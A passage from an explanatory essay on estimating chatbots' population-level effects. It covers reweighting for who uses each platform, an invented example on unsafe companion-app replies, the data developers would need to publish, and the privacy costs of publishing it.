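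The cause, they argue, is who uses each platform. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of conversations on consumer Claude, so they are overrepresented by a factor of about 9.4. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations, which gives a factor of 0.08. To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's exposure score by its factor:

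> reweighted exposure = exposure on the platform / (share of conversations / share of jobs)

The estimated fall in employment shrinks from 0.14 points to 0.01 for the main measure, which is based largely on Claude's records. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, it shrinks from 0.19 points to 0.11.

The correction accounts for which occupations appear on a platform, but not for which tasks people in each occupation use it for. Yin and Ogut therefore report a range of 0.01 to 0.14 points instead of a single corrected figure. They argue that the true effect lies within this range if both kinds of selection work in the same direction, but no existing data can confirm that assumption.

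If a safety analyst borrows this method, the true rate can fall outside the range between the raw and reweighted estimates. In an invented example, a companion app gives unsafe replies to 8 in 1,000 vulnerable users and 1 in 1,000 others. Vulnerable people make up 40% of its users, so its overall rate is 3.8 per 1,000. Reweighting to a population in which 10% are vulnerable gives 1.7. But if the app attracts the most troubled vulnerable people, and the rate among all vulnerable people would be only 5 per 1,000, the population rate is 1.4, which is below the range. Both kinds of selection raised the estimate, and reweighting corrected only for the share of users who are vulnerable. Selection effects that act in the same direction therefore don't guarantee that the range contains the true rate. Here, something else would also have to make the reweighted estimate too small, as random error in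 a measure of exposure can.

A regulator investigating current harm should not reweight at all, because 3.8 is the rate among the people who use the app now.

### What a developer would need to publish

Outsiders need each part of the formula to estimate a population effect. A developer would have to publish at least the following, with dates and model versions.

| Data | What outsiders could do with it |
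|---|---|
| Number of people using the tool each week, by age, sex and country | Calculate adoption rates from census figures |
| Amount of use in each group, including the heaviest 1% of users | Find out whether exposure is concentrated in a few people |
| Rates of serious problems per user and per reply, with the checker's error rates and a list of excluded conversations | Compare models and correct for false alarms |
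| Answers from a random sample of users to the health questions in a national survey | Estimate adoption among vulnerable people |
| Adoption and later outcomes for people who did and did not get early access at random | Estimate the effect of access and the effect of use |

The first four rows describe who uses the tool and what it does in conversation. Without the last row, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tool had changed anyone's life. That evidence may be easier to collect than it sounds, because companies often release features gradually. Alibaba gave its assistant to half of the staff in the trial four weeks before the rest, which made it possible to compare the two groups. A chatbot company could do the same with a new memory feature or voice, then survey both groups some months later, including people who had stopped using the product. This would measure the effect of the feature,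 not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

All of these measurements reduce users' privacy. Sheahan and Carroll note that companies generally can't share real conversations because they are private, and filling in the table takes only totals and survey answers. But totals can identify people when groups are small. A common protection is to withhold any figure based on fewer than a set number of people. If OpenAI withheld every count below 100, it could publish its rate of possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) only for groups of more than about 143,000 weekly users, and the published data would leave out the smallest and most unusual groups.

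Asking for consent protects people better but brings back selection bias, since people who agree to share their health details or chats may differ from those who refuse. A company could instead infer from conversations who is depressed or isolated, which would cover everyone. But it would then hold sensitive health records on millions of people who hadn't agreed to this, and a leak could harm the vulnerable users the data were meant to protect. It would be safer for outside researchers to write the analysis and for the company to run it on its own records and release only the totals. The researchers would then have to trust that the company had run the analysis correctly, unless an auditor could inspect the records.
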